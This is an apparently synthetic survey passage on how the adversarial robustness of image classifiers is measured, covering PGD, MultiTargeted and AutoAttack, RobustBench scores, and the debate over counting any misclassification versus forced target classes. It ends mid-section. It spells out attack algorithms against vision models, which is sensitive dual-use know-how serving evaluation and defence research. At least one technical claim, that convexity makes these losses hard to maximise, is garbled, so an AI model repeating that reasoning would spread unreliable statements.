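# Measuring adversarial robustness on image benchmarks with many similar classes

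## What an attack on an image classifier can achieve, and how it is scored

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which an image classifier keeps giving the right label when someone deliberately alters the image. The alterations are small, often too small to see. An altered image is an *adversarial example* if the change stays within a set limit and a classifier that labelled the original correctly now gets it wrong. Researchers measure robustness by attacking a classifier on each test image in a public collection of labelled images and counting the outcomes. A classifier with a thousand possible labels can mislabel each image in 999 ways, and researchers disagree about which of these errors a score should count.

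### From class scores to a label

A digital colour image of 32 × 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each pixel, each between 0 and 255. From these numbers a neural network computes one score for each class, called a *logit*. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines the classifier's label as the class with the largest of these numbers. This is also the class with the highest logit, because softmax does not change the order of the classes.

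Suppose a three-class classifier gives a photograph of a Siberian husky a logit of 5.0 for "Siberian husky", 4.5 for "malamute" and −2.0 for "toaster". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 62%, 38% and 0.06%. An attacker has to close a logit gap of 0.5 to change the label to "malamute", but a gap of 7 to change it to "toaster". In both cases, the label changes as soon as the new class has the highest logit, however small the margin.

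### The perturbation budget

The *perturbation budget*, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an image. Carlini and Wagner describe three common ways to measure the change. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ, the L2 distance is the Euclidean distance between the two images' colour values, and the L∞ distance is the largest change to any single colour value. Under an L∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker may raise or lower every colour value in the image at once, each by at most 8 steps out of 255.

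Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of these distances matches human perception perfectly. A very small budget can still be enough for an attack. In one extreme case, they made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier of the time, mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of 1/255.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the basic tool for finding adversarial examples. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard attack for testing and training robust networks. PGD assumes the attacker knows the network's weights. The untargeted form, which succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong class, runs as follows.

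1. Add a random amount between −ε and +ε to every colour value, so that the search starts at a random point in the box.
2. Compute the loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. Compute also its gradient: for every colour value, whether the loss rises or falls as that value goes up, and how steeply.
3. Keep only the sign of the gradient, and move every colour value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
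4. Project: wherever a value has drifted more than ε from the original, bring it back to the edge of the box.
5. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

With Π for the projection and y for the true class, one round is

xⱼ₊₁ = Π( xⱼ + α · sign ∇L(xⱼ, y) ).

The targeted form succeeds only if the classifier gives one class t that the attacker chose beforehand. Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, write it with two changes. The target replaces the true class in the loss, and the plus becomes a minus:

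xⱼ₊₁ = Π( xⱼ − α · sign ∇L(xⱼ, t) ).

An untargeted attack moves the image away from its true class until the classifier predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack moves it towards the target class t.

Running PGD for more rounds makes the attack stronger, up to a point. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class benchmark, Mądry and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples and then attacked it with ε = 8 (out of 255) and steps of 2. The network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. A single-step attack reduced this to 56.1%, seven rounds of PGD to 50.0% and twenty rounds to 45.8%.

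Those figures are out of date, and they were only ever upper limits. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which is evidence that PGD rarely misses a much better attack of the same kind. But they wrote that nobody can be certain a given attack finds the worst example. A weak test can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Defensive distillation, an earlier defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had reportedly cut attackers' success from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then found adversarial examples for 100% of the images they tried. Evaluators have since moved from single attacks to combinations of them. The public leaderboard that *RobustBench* describes uses AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks that improved on almost all the evaluations in the defences'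 original publications. The leaderboard's maintainers still invite anyone with a better attack to submit it.

### The benchmarks and their classes

Four image collections matter most here, and they differ in how many classes they have and in how alike the classes are.

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, with 1,000 test images each. Six are animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse) and four are vehicles (airplane, automobile, ship, truck). Krizhevsky, one of the dataset's creators, lists the classes on its page without grouping them, but Ma and colleagues use the animal/vehicle split, and so does *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021).

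CIFAR-100 officially groups its classes into 20 *superclasses* of five related classes each. The "trees" superclass, for instance, contains maple, oak, palm, pine and willow. A wrong answer is a *near miss* if it is in the true class's superclass and a *far error* if it is not. Similar classes are sometimes in different superclasses. Labeling a bus as a streetcar is a far error because bus is in "vehicles 1" and streetcar is in "vehicles 2", and labeling a wolf as a fox is also a far error.

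Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64 × 64 pixel images. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet* lists 500 training, 50 validation and 50 test images per class.

The version of ImageNet that nearly all robustness work uses has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), each class is a *synset*, a set of synonyms, in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific. No class is an ancestor of another, so "dog" cannot be a class alongside "whippet". In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. They have not released the labels of the 100,000 test images, so researchers usually test on the 50,000 validation images, as *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable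 Models* (2026) still does.

WordNet has many levels, and none is marked as the superclass level, so researchers have to choose the superclasses themselves. Even the number of dog classes varies between sources. Russakovsky and colleagues count 120 breeds. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) counts 118, leaving out wolves, foxes and wild dogs, and the "Dog" group in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) also has 118 classes. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) sorts all 1,000 classes by hand into 11 superclasses and puts 130 under "Dogs". Mistaking a husky for a wolf could therefore count as a near miss in one study and a far error in another. The table below uses 118 dog classes.

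| Benchmark | Classes | Images usual for testing | Wrong classes inside the superclass | Wrong classes outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10,000 | 5 for an animal, 3 for a vehicle | 4 for an animal, 6 for a vehicle |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 10,000 | 4 | 95 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 10,000 | depends on the grouping | depends on the grouping |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 50,000 | 117 for a dog | 882 for a dog |

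### Reachable classes

For any one image, an attacker with a fixed budget can make the classifier predict some wrong classes but not others. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions*, call a class *reachable* from an input if a targeted attack can produce it within the budget. They worked on spoken commands, but the definition applies unchanged to images. Their set of reachable classes includes the true class, but we exclude it here for convenience.

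Take a classifier with K classes and an image x that it labels correctly. Let R(x) be the set of wrong classes that the classifier gives to at least one image within the budget around x, and let |R| be the number of classes in that set, which lies between 0 and K − 1. A larger budget can only add classes to R. This notation is not standard in the literature; it serves here to write the different scores in the same terms. For a perfect attacker, they are these:

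- An untargeted attack succeeds if R is not empty.
- A targeted attack on class t succeeds if R contains t. With a target drawn at random from the K − 1 wrong classes, the expected success is |R|/(K − 1).
- With the *easiest target*, the attack succeeds if R contains any class at all, which is the same condition as for the untargeted attack.
- With the *hardest target*, the attack succeeds only if R contains every wrong class.
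- A far error is possible if R contains at least one class outside the true superclass.

The terms "easiest" and "hardest" avoid confusion, because papers use "worst case" in opposite senses. Carlini and Wagner take the attacker's point of view, so their "best case" is the target class that is easiest to attack and their "worst case" is the hardest. Ma and colleagues use "worst-case" for an attack that tries every class outside the true superclass in turn and stops at the first success, which amounts to attacking the easiest far target.

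Suppose an attack can make a classifier mistake an ImageNet photograph of a dog only for one of 12 other breeds. The classifier fails the untargeted test on this image, since any of the 12 counts as an error. If the target is instead chosen at random from the other 999 classes, the attack succeeds with probability 12/999, or 1.2%. It cannot cause a far error, because every class it can reach is a dog breed. The table compares this image with four other hypothetical dog photographs.

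| Reachable classes | Untargeted attack | Random target | Far error | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | fails | 0% | impossible | fails |
| 12 other breeds | succeeds | 1.2% | impossible | fails |
| All 117 other breeds | succeeds | 11.7% | impossible | fails |
| "Toaster" only | succeeds | 0.1% | possible | fails |
| All 999 wrong classes | succeeds | 100% | possible | succeeds |

For any single image, the hardest-target score is never higher than the random-target score, which is never higher than the untargeted score. The random-target score can be higher or lower than the score that counts only far errors. The image with 117 reachable breeds looks over a hundred times more exposed than the "toaster" image when the target is random, but it looks safe when only far errors count.

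Real attacks find only part of R. One run of untargeted PGD ends on a single class, so at best it shows that R is not empty. To map R, Vadillo and colleagues run a targeted attack on every class. This takes little computation with ten classes. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) did much the same on small images and found that changing one pixel could push the average image to about two wrong classes, while changing five pixels could push a considerable number of images to eight of the nine wrong classes. ImageNet's validation set would require 999 attacks on each of 50,000 images, or about 50 million attacks. With twenty rounds per attack, that is about a billion gradient computations.

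Carlini and Wagner reduced the computation by sampling 100 random targets per image instead of trying all 999. For the dog with 12 reachable breeds, a sample of that size would miss all 12 about 28% of the time, and the image would be wrongly counted as robust. Reachable targets also go uncounted when the search gets stuck. Measured success rates are therefore lower limits on what an attacker could do, and measured robust accuracies are upper limits on true robust accuracy.

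### Which images go into the denominator

R(x) describes one image that the classifier labels correctly before any attack. A score for a whole benchmark must also account for the images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, and papers do this in different ways.

Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an untargeted attack then flips 600 of the 800. *Robust accuracy*, the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly after an untargeted attack, is 200/1,000, or 20%. The success rate over correctly classified images is 600/800, or 75%. A third figure, one minus robust accuracy, is 80%, and *ROOM* (2022), a study of attacks under real-time constraints, defines the attack success rate in this way, as one minus classification accuracy. The 80% includes 200 images on which the attacker had nothing to do. If images that were wrong before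 the attack stay wrong after it, the figures are linked:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate over correctly classified images).

On that assumption, the attack fooled the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues on 47.5% of the images it had classified correctly, while the formula in *ROOM* gives 54.2%. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under attack.

Attack success rate and robust accuracy can rank two classifiers differently. Suppose classifier A has 90% clean accuracy and the attack causes it to misclassify half of the images it originally got right, while classifier B has 60% clean accuracy and loses 40% of its correct images. The attack has a lower success rate against B, but A has the higher robust accuracy, 45% compared with 36%.

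Part of the confusion comes from differing definitions of an adversarial example. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, distinguish three, in which the new label differs from the classifier's earlier label, from the true label of the altered image, or from the true label of the original. They note that the three nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the changes are small. But if the classifier already had the original image wrong, the definition based on the original's true label counts the image as adversarial with no alteration, while the one based on the classifier's earlier label would count it even if the alteration corrected the mistake.

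In a hypothetical targeted attack on the same 1,000 images, each of the 800 correctly classified ones gets a random target. Of these, 40 reach their target, 100 end up in another wrong class and 660 keep the right label. The *targeted success rate*, the share of attacked images that the classifier assigns to the chosen target, is 40/800, or 5%. *Accuracy under targeted attack*, the share of all images that the classifier still labels correctly, is 660/1,000, or 66%. Subtracting that from 100% gives 34%, nearly seven times the targeted success rate. *ROOM* uses targeted attacks, but its formula similarly raises the success rate by also counting images that end up in a wrong class other than the target. *You Only Query Once* (2021) more strictly counts a targeted attack as successful only if the classifier puts the altered image in the target class and had not already put the original there.

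## The case for counting every misclassification

Many researchers count an attack as successful if it pushes an image into any wrong class, and they report the result as robust accuracy. The argument for this measure comes from security, where attackers choose which error to cause. A claim that a classifier is safe must therefore hold even for the easiest error to cause.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explain in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to defeat a defence, whereas a defender must show that no attack can succeed. The harder test is therefore different for attackers and defenders. Forcing an image into a chosen class is harder for an attacker than causing any error, and the three prefer to judge attacks on ImageNet that way. For a defender, they write, it is harder to argue robustness to untargeted attacks, which succeed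 if they cause any error.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) point out in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* that a defence that withstands only targeted attacks, for example with random targets, is weaker than one that withstands untargeted attacks. They were criticising adversarial logit pairing, a defence whose inventors claimed robustness only to targeted attacks.

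This follows from the definition of reachable classes. If R is empty for an image, every targeted attack on it fails and no far error is possible. If a classifier's true robust accuracy is 60%, an attacker can push at most 40% of the images into a wrong class, whether the goal is a particular class, a distant one or any error. A low random-target score doesn't provide a similar limit. For example, a random-target attack almost always fails on the dog image with 12 reachable breeds, but an untargeted attack succeeds.

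Counting every error also means researchers don't have to decide which classes are alike. As we saw, they cannot agree on how many ImageNet classes are dogs. The untargeted score requires only the true label and a budget, so two laboratories that disagree about whether huskies and wolves are alike will still measure the same thing. Similarity between classes is also a poor guide to harm. ImageNet has separate classes for garter snakes and Indian cobras, and a person who mistakes a cobra for a garter snake could die. A score that excluded confusions between snakes would exclude that one too. The people who build a benchmark cannot know which confusions will matter to its later users, and they don't have to guess if they count all of them.

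### Why a measured score is an upper bound

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because an attack can miss adversarial examples. A stronger attack gives a tighter limit, as Engstrom and colleagues point out. If an image has to survive every attack to count as robust, adding another attack can lower the score but never raise it.

Measured robust accuracy can be much lower under a strong test than under a weak one. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 training method with 51.31% robust accuracy under fifty rounds of PGD at 8/255, but only 42.43% under AutoAttack, the ensemble of attacks described below.

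Some defences fail by a much wider margin because they make adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*, meaning that the gradient gave PGD no useful direction to follow. The researchers designed attacks to get around this problem and broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

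They also list signs that a search for adversarial examples has gone wrong. An attacker with an unlimited perturbation budget can replace the entire image, so an attack that still succeeds less than 100% of the time must have a fault. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples where gradient-based search finds none. An attacker who sees only the classifier's outputs should not do better than one who also knows its weights.

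### MultiTargeted

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, found that aiming at the wrong classes one at a time often makes an untargeted test stronger, even though the attack has to reach only one of them.

Ordinary untargeted PGD commonly uses either the cross-entropy or the *margin loss*, which is the highest wrong logit minus the true one:

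L = maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ − zᵧ.

The classifier is wrong when this number is positive. Each round of PGD raises whichever wrong class happens to be ahead at that point. MultiTargeted instead picks one wrong class t for each restart and uses

Lₜ = zₜ − zᵧ.

Each restart targets a different wrong class t, until all of them have been tried. Although each search is targeted, the attack succeeds if it finds any misclassified image, so the score is still ordinary robust accuracy.

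Gowal and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a classifier that has three classes and takes a single number as input. The true class is 0, and the attacker may shift the input by an amount δ between −1 and 1. The following numbers are ours, but they fit the example:

- z₁ − z₀ = −1 + 0.8δ, which is highest at δ = 1, where it equals −0.2
- z₂ − z₀ = −1 − 1.2δ, which is highest at δ = −1, where it equals +0.2

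Class 1 comes close to the true class but never overtakes it, while class 2 overtakes it near the left edge. The margin loss is the larger of the two expressions. To the right of zero, the expression for class 1 is larger, so PGD climbs to δ = 1 and gets stuck on a correctly classified input. To the left of zero, PGD climbs to δ = −1 and succeeds. A random start falls to the right of zero half the time, so two restarts succeed with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%. MultiTargeted's run on class 1 also fails, but its run on class 2 moves left from any starting point and always succeeds. In a more extreme version, where far fewer starting points lead to the error, ordinary PGD with two restarts succeeds only 25% of the time.

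The same reasoning gives a theorem for linear models with any number of inputs. In a linear model each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and so is the difference between two logits. Its gradient is the same everywhere. Under an L∞ budget, gradient ascent therefore moves each input to the edge that raises the difference, and it arrives at the same maximum from any start. One run per wrong class finds the highest value of every zₜ − zᵧ. The largest of these values is also the highest value of the margin loss, because the order of the two maximisations makes no difference:

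maxₓ maxₜ (zₜ − zᵧ) = maxₜ maxₓ (zₜ − zᵧ).

With K classes, K − 1 restarts are thus enough to find an adversarial example if one exists. Ordinary PGD has no such guarantee because the margin loss and the cross-entropy are convex functions of the input, which makes them hard to maximise. They can have several local maxima at the edges of the permitted region.

The theorem holds for any convex set of permitted changes, and Gowal and colleagues extend it to deep networks that behave linearly within the budget. There is no guarantee for other networks, and Gowal and colleagues construct cases in which ordinary PGD is more likely to succeed.

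A simulation of a million attacks on random linear classifiers, with weights and biases drawn between −1 and 1, measured how often ordinary PGD misses. With three classes and two restarts, ordinary PGD succeeded 96.16% of the time, whereas MultiTargeted is certain to succeed whenever an adversarial example exists. Ordinary PGD never failed when both wrong classes were reachable, but it succeeded 92.39% of the time when only one was. In tests with more classes, it also missed more often as the number of reachable classes fell.

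Missed errors matter when comparing defences. A good defence leaves few reachable classes per image, and ordinary PGD is most likely to miss an error when there are few. Suppose a defence leaves only one reachable class for every image. An ideal untargeted attack would still fool the classifier every time, but the classifier would appear somewhat robust under ordinary PGD.

#### Results on real networks

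On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues gave tuned ordinary PGD and MultiTargeted the same computation, 180,000 gradient steps per image. PGD reduced the accuracy of a network from Mądry and colleagues to 44.51%, and MultiTargeted reduced it to 44.05%. On a network trained with TRADES, another form of adversarial training, PGD reduced accuracy to 53.70% and MultiTargeted to 53.07%.

These gains are small, but ordinary PGD could not match them by running longer. Its results levelled off as the number of restarts increased, which suggests that for some images very few starting points lead to an error. On the network from Mądry and colleagues, MultiTargeted with one restart per target did better than ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts.

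The advantage disappeared on MNIST, a ten-class set of handwritten digits, where ordinary PGD reduced accuracy to 88.21% and MultiTargeted reduced it to 88.43%. Gowal and colleagues found that the network is far from linear around its test images, so a single run per target can get stuck and extra restarts matter more than the choice of loss.

MultiTargeted was tested on three ImageNet networks with perturbations of up to 16/255. All three had been adversarially trained against random targets. Attacking all 999 wrong classes for each image would have taken a lot of compute, so the attack was limited to the T wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered image. MultiTargeted was the stronger attack on all three networks when T was 2 or more.

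MultiTargeted also changed the comparison between two of the networks, a standard ResNet-152 and a version with extra "denoising" blocks. The denoising network looked more robust under ordinary untargeted PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted. The denoising network's creators had reported that it was stronger against random targets. Gowal and colleagues suggest that both results could hold because the denoising network has fewer reachable classes. That would lower the success rate of random-target attacks and make ordinary PGD miss more often, without making more images safe from every misclassification. They did not count the reachable classes, so this explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, both the random-target test and ordinary PGD overstated how well the denoising blocks protect against an attacker who will accept any error.

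### AutoAttack

Evaluators using MultiTargeted still had to choose step sizes and numbers of restarts. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) designed AutoAttack to need no tuning for each new defence. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if none of the four causes a misclassification.

| Component | How it searches | Classes it aims at | Effort per image |
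|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD with automatic step sizes, on the cross-entropy | any wrong class | 1 run of 100 rounds |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | the same search on a rescaled difference of logits | 9 targets | 9 runs of 100 rounds |
| Targeted FAB | looks for the smallest change that crosses into the target class | 9 targets | 9 runs of 100 rounds |
| Square Attack | random changes, using the classifier's scores but no gradients | any wrong class | up to 5,000 queries |

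Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole box. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. After each halving, it resumes from the best point so far. The search therefore explores widely at first and later refines the most promising region.

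A defence can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, even by accident, by scaling up its logits. The husky photograph from earlier has logits of 5.0 for "Siberian husky", 4.5 for "malamute" and −2.0 for "toaster". If the classifier multiplied all its logits by 1,000, it would still give every image the same label, but the probability of "Siberian husky" would be so close to 1 that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would round it to exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy would then be zero, so PGD would have no gradient to follow.

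Croce and Hein's *difference of logits ratio* (DLR) avoids this by dividing the gap between the true class and the best wrong class by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

DLR = −(zᵧ − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. For the husky this is −0.5/7, or about −0.07, both before and after the multiplication. The targeted version puts zₜ in place of the best wrong logit and slightly changes the denominator. On one CIFAR-10 defence with 81.30% clean accuracy, APGD with the cross-entropy left 79.67% of images correctly labelled, so the defence looked almost perfect. Targeted APGD with the DLR loss left 41.16%.

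**Attacks of different kinds.** The ensemble includes Square Attack for defences whose gradients mislead every other component. Another CIFAR-10 defence had a clean accuracy of 79.28%. Targeted FAB did not lower it at all, targeted APGD lowered it to 32.34%, and Square Attack lowered it to 20.44%. The full ensemble lowered it to 18.50%, further than any component alone, because different attacks succeeded on different images.

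Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defences, not counting defences that use randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one network, where it was within 0.03 percentage points of the reported figure. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8.

One MNIST network also has a known lower bound. Its creators had proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack measured an upper bound of 93.96%, so the true figure lies within a range of 0.64 points. Most networks have no comparable proof, so only their upper bound is known.

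#### Nine targets

Two of the four components target chosen classes, partly to reduce computation. Untargeted FAB compares the true class with every other class in each round, which requires the gradient of every logit. That means 10 gradients on CIFAR-10 but 1,000 on ImageNet, which Croce and Hein consider prohibitive in both computation and memory. Targeted FAB uses only the boundary between the true class and one target, so with a fixed number of targets, the resources it needs do not grow with the number of classes. Croce and Hein chose as targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered image.

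Targeted attacks were also usually stronger than untargeted ones. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted APGD-DLR gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted version in 35 of 36 comparisons, and targeted FAB did so in 29 of 32. The largest difference was on a CIFAR-10 network, where robust accuracy was 35.93% under targeted APGD-DLR and 48.41% under the untargeted version. On an ImageNet network with a perturbation bound of 4/255, the figures were 27.7% and 32.0%.

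The comparison somewhat favours the targeted attacks because they ran nine times per image, while the untargeted ones had five restarts. It also provides little evidence about benchmarks with many classes. All 32 FAB comparisons used CIFAR-10, and only four of the 36 for APGD-DLR used CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. On MNIST, untargeted attacks usually did better, as Gowal and colleagues had also found.

On CIFAR-10, nine targets cover every wrong class. On CIFAR-100 they cover 9 of 99 (9.1%), and on ImageNet 9 of 999 (0.9%). The guarantee for linear models requires a run for every wrong class, so it does not apply on ImageNet. If the only reachable class for an image ranks fiftieth on the original image, neither targeted component will target it, and APGD-CE or Square Attack would have to find it without targeting it.

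In Croce and Hein's tests on two ImageNet networks, with 1,000 images each, targeted APGD-DLR alone reduced accuracy to 27.7% and 28.3%, and the full ensemble reduced it to 27.6% and 28.3%. APGD-CE and Square Attack could have ended in any of the 999 wrong classes, yet they added almost nothing to the ensemble. Limiting the targeted attack to nine classes therefore probably misses few errors, at least on these two networks. But neither APGD-CE nor Square Attack tries each of the remaining 990 classes in turn, so there could still be errors that only such a search would find.

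### The RobustBench leaderboards

The *RobustBench* leaderboards rank classifiers by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so confusing two similar classes counts as much as confusing two unrelated ones. The maintainers accept only classifiers that have useful gradients, give the same output every time and do not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. In their experience, defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without becoming much more robust.

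The maintainers also worry that new defences may become adapted to AutoAttack. They therefore invite *adaptive attacks*, which researchers design against one specific defence. They aim to show the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found. An early version of the RobustBench website, from around the end of 2020, already listed its top CIFAR-10 network at 65.87%, the figure from the network's own paper, because AutoAttack's figure was higher, at 65.88%.

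The table gives the highest robust accuracies in the *RobustBench* model tables as of 22 May 2026. We calculated the fifth column, the attack's success rate over correctly classified images, using the formula given earlier.

| Benchmark | L∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Success over correctly classified images | Wrong classes targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21.3% | 9 of 9 |
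| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 43.3% | 9 of 99 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 24.1% | 9 of 999 |

Without adversarial training, the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks have clean accuracies of 94.78% and 76.52%, but both have a robust accuracy of 0.00%. The ImageNet row uses half the perturbation budget, and its images and networks are different, so it does not show that a thousand classes are easier to defend than a hundred.

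These may not be the best scores to date, because the model tables omit a few networks on the full leaderboards and have no entries from 2025 or 2026 for these three tests. As of September 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the project's last code change as 31 March 2025.

### Current practice and its critics

AutoAttack remains the usual test even in papers that never submit to the leaderboard. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) calls it the standard tool of the reference benchmark. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) says AutoAttack is popular because its settings are fixed, it checks convergence automatically and it includes a variety of attacks. The paper runs it on 1,024 validation images at several budgets.

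*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that AutoAttack is too strong for comparing ordinary classifiers, because it pushes nearly all networks without adversarial robustness below 10% accuracy. The paper mainly uses a combination of single-step attacks and PGD instead. From a security standpoint, a score near zero is correct for a network that an attacker can almost always fool. A weaker attack spreads the scores out, but some of the spread may reflect how well each network resists that particular attack. Smaller perturbation budgets can separate the networks without weakening the attack's search. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), for example, runs AutoAttack at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

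*Beyond Accuracy* also repeats earlier criticisms that AutoAttack changes images enough to be easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. The first criticism is largely about the perturbation budget, which would be the same for any other attack.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) focus more on how researchers run attacks in general. Public software libraries often contain rewritten versions of attacks that nobody has checked against the original code, and some have bugs or perform worse without warning. Researchers also apply computation limits inconsistently. Two robust accuracies may therefore differ only because different software produced them.

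If attackers can choose the easiest error, they can also choose the easiest kind of change to the image, but a leaderboard with a single L∞ budget tests only one kind. *Auto-ART* (2026) evaluates ten networks from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard under L∞, L2 and L1 budgets, and claims that testing several kinds exposes worst-case failures that testing only one hides.

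## The case for counting only forced target classes

Some researchers count an attack as successful only if the classifier outputs a class that the attacker chose beforehand. They argue that on a benchmark with many similar classes, a wrong label may prove little. A small perturbation may be enough to change "husky" to "malamute", whereas making the classifier output "fire truck" requires real control over its output.

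In a footnote to their 2018 study of nine defences, Athalye and colleagues argued that misclassification is a less meaningful metric on ImageNet because confusing closely related classes, such as a German shepherd with a Doberman, may not mean much. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran untargeted attacks on the whole test set. On ImageNet, they therefore picked 1,000 images at random, gave each a random target class, and reported the attack's success rate alongside the classifier's accuracy. Two of the nine defences were claimed to be robust on ImageNet, and the attacks reduced the accuracy of both to 0%.

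A random target on ImageNet is usually far from the true class. For a dog photograph, 882 of the 999 wrong classes (88%) are not dogs, so an attack that reaches most of its random targets cannot be succeeding mainly by confusing similar breeds. If a perfect attacker reached 98% of its random targets, the average image would have about 979 reachable classes.

A low score is harder to interpret, because the attack may be weak or the random draw may rarely pick a reachable class, as with the dog that had 12 reachable breeds. The measure is therefore better for judging attacks than defences, and Athalye and colleagues offered it as "a more meaningful metric for evaluating attacks".

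People who design attacks still reason this way. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) calls targeted attacks both a more severe threat than untargeted ones and strictly more difficult. The severity depends on what the attacker wants. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can use any permitted class, so a targeted score understates that threat. An untargeted score overstates the threat to a face-recognition lock, because an attacker trying to open it must be mistaken for one particular person.

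### Choosing the target

A targeted score depends heavily on how the target is chosen. Carlini and Wagner set out three rules for choosing it in 2016. Their "average case" uses a random target. For the other two, they attack every wrong class and report either the easiest target (the "best case") or the hardest (the "worst case").

Their attacks search for the smallest change that produces the target class, so a target's difficulty is measured as a distance. Suppose a classifier has only three wrong classes for a husky photograph, and the smallest successful changes are 0.4 for "malamute", 1.1 for "wolf" and 2.5 for "toaster". The distance is 0.4 for the easiest target, 2.5 for the hardest, and about 1.3 on average for a random target.

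A perfect untargeted attack on the husky would also find 0.4. Carlini and Wagner left untargeted attacks out of their study because they considered them a more efficient, and often less accurate, way to attack every target and keep the closest result. They also note that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, the easiest target requires no change for the other 20% of images.

A sample of 100 random targets per ImageNet image has only a 10% chance of including the easiest target class, and the same chance of including the hardest. The sample can therefore underestimate how hard the hardest target is and overestimate how hard the easiest is, which makes the classifier's weakest point look stronger than it is.

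The *least-likely-class target* is a cheaper substitute for the hardest target. The attacker runs the classifier on the unaltered image and aims at the class with the lowest logit, which takes one attack per image instead of 999. But the class with the lowest logit is not always the hardest to reach. In a linear model, ignoring the limits on colour values at 0 and 255, the largest lead that a target t can gain over the true class y under an L∞ budget is

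max (zₜ − zᵧ) = (zₜ − zᵧ on the original image) + ε · Σ |wₜ − wᵧ|,

where wₜ and wᵧ are the weights that produce the two logits, and the sum runs over all the colour values. A class that starts 7 behind and can gain 8 is reachable. One that starts 6 behind and can gain only 5 is not, although it ranked higher on the original image.

### The dispute over adversarial logit pairing

The recommendation to use targets on ImageNet soon found its way into the evaluation of a defence. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, set out to make adversarial training work on ImageNet, where earlier defences had error rates of about 99% under strong attacks. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give an altered image its correct label. Adversarial logit pairing also asks it to give the altered image much the same logits as the original. It does this by adding a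 penalty to the training loss:

J + λ · (1/m) · Σ L( f(x), f(x̃) ),

where J is the usual adversarial training loss, f(x) and f(x̃) are the logits for an original image and its altered version, L measures the difference between them, m is the number of images in the batch and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

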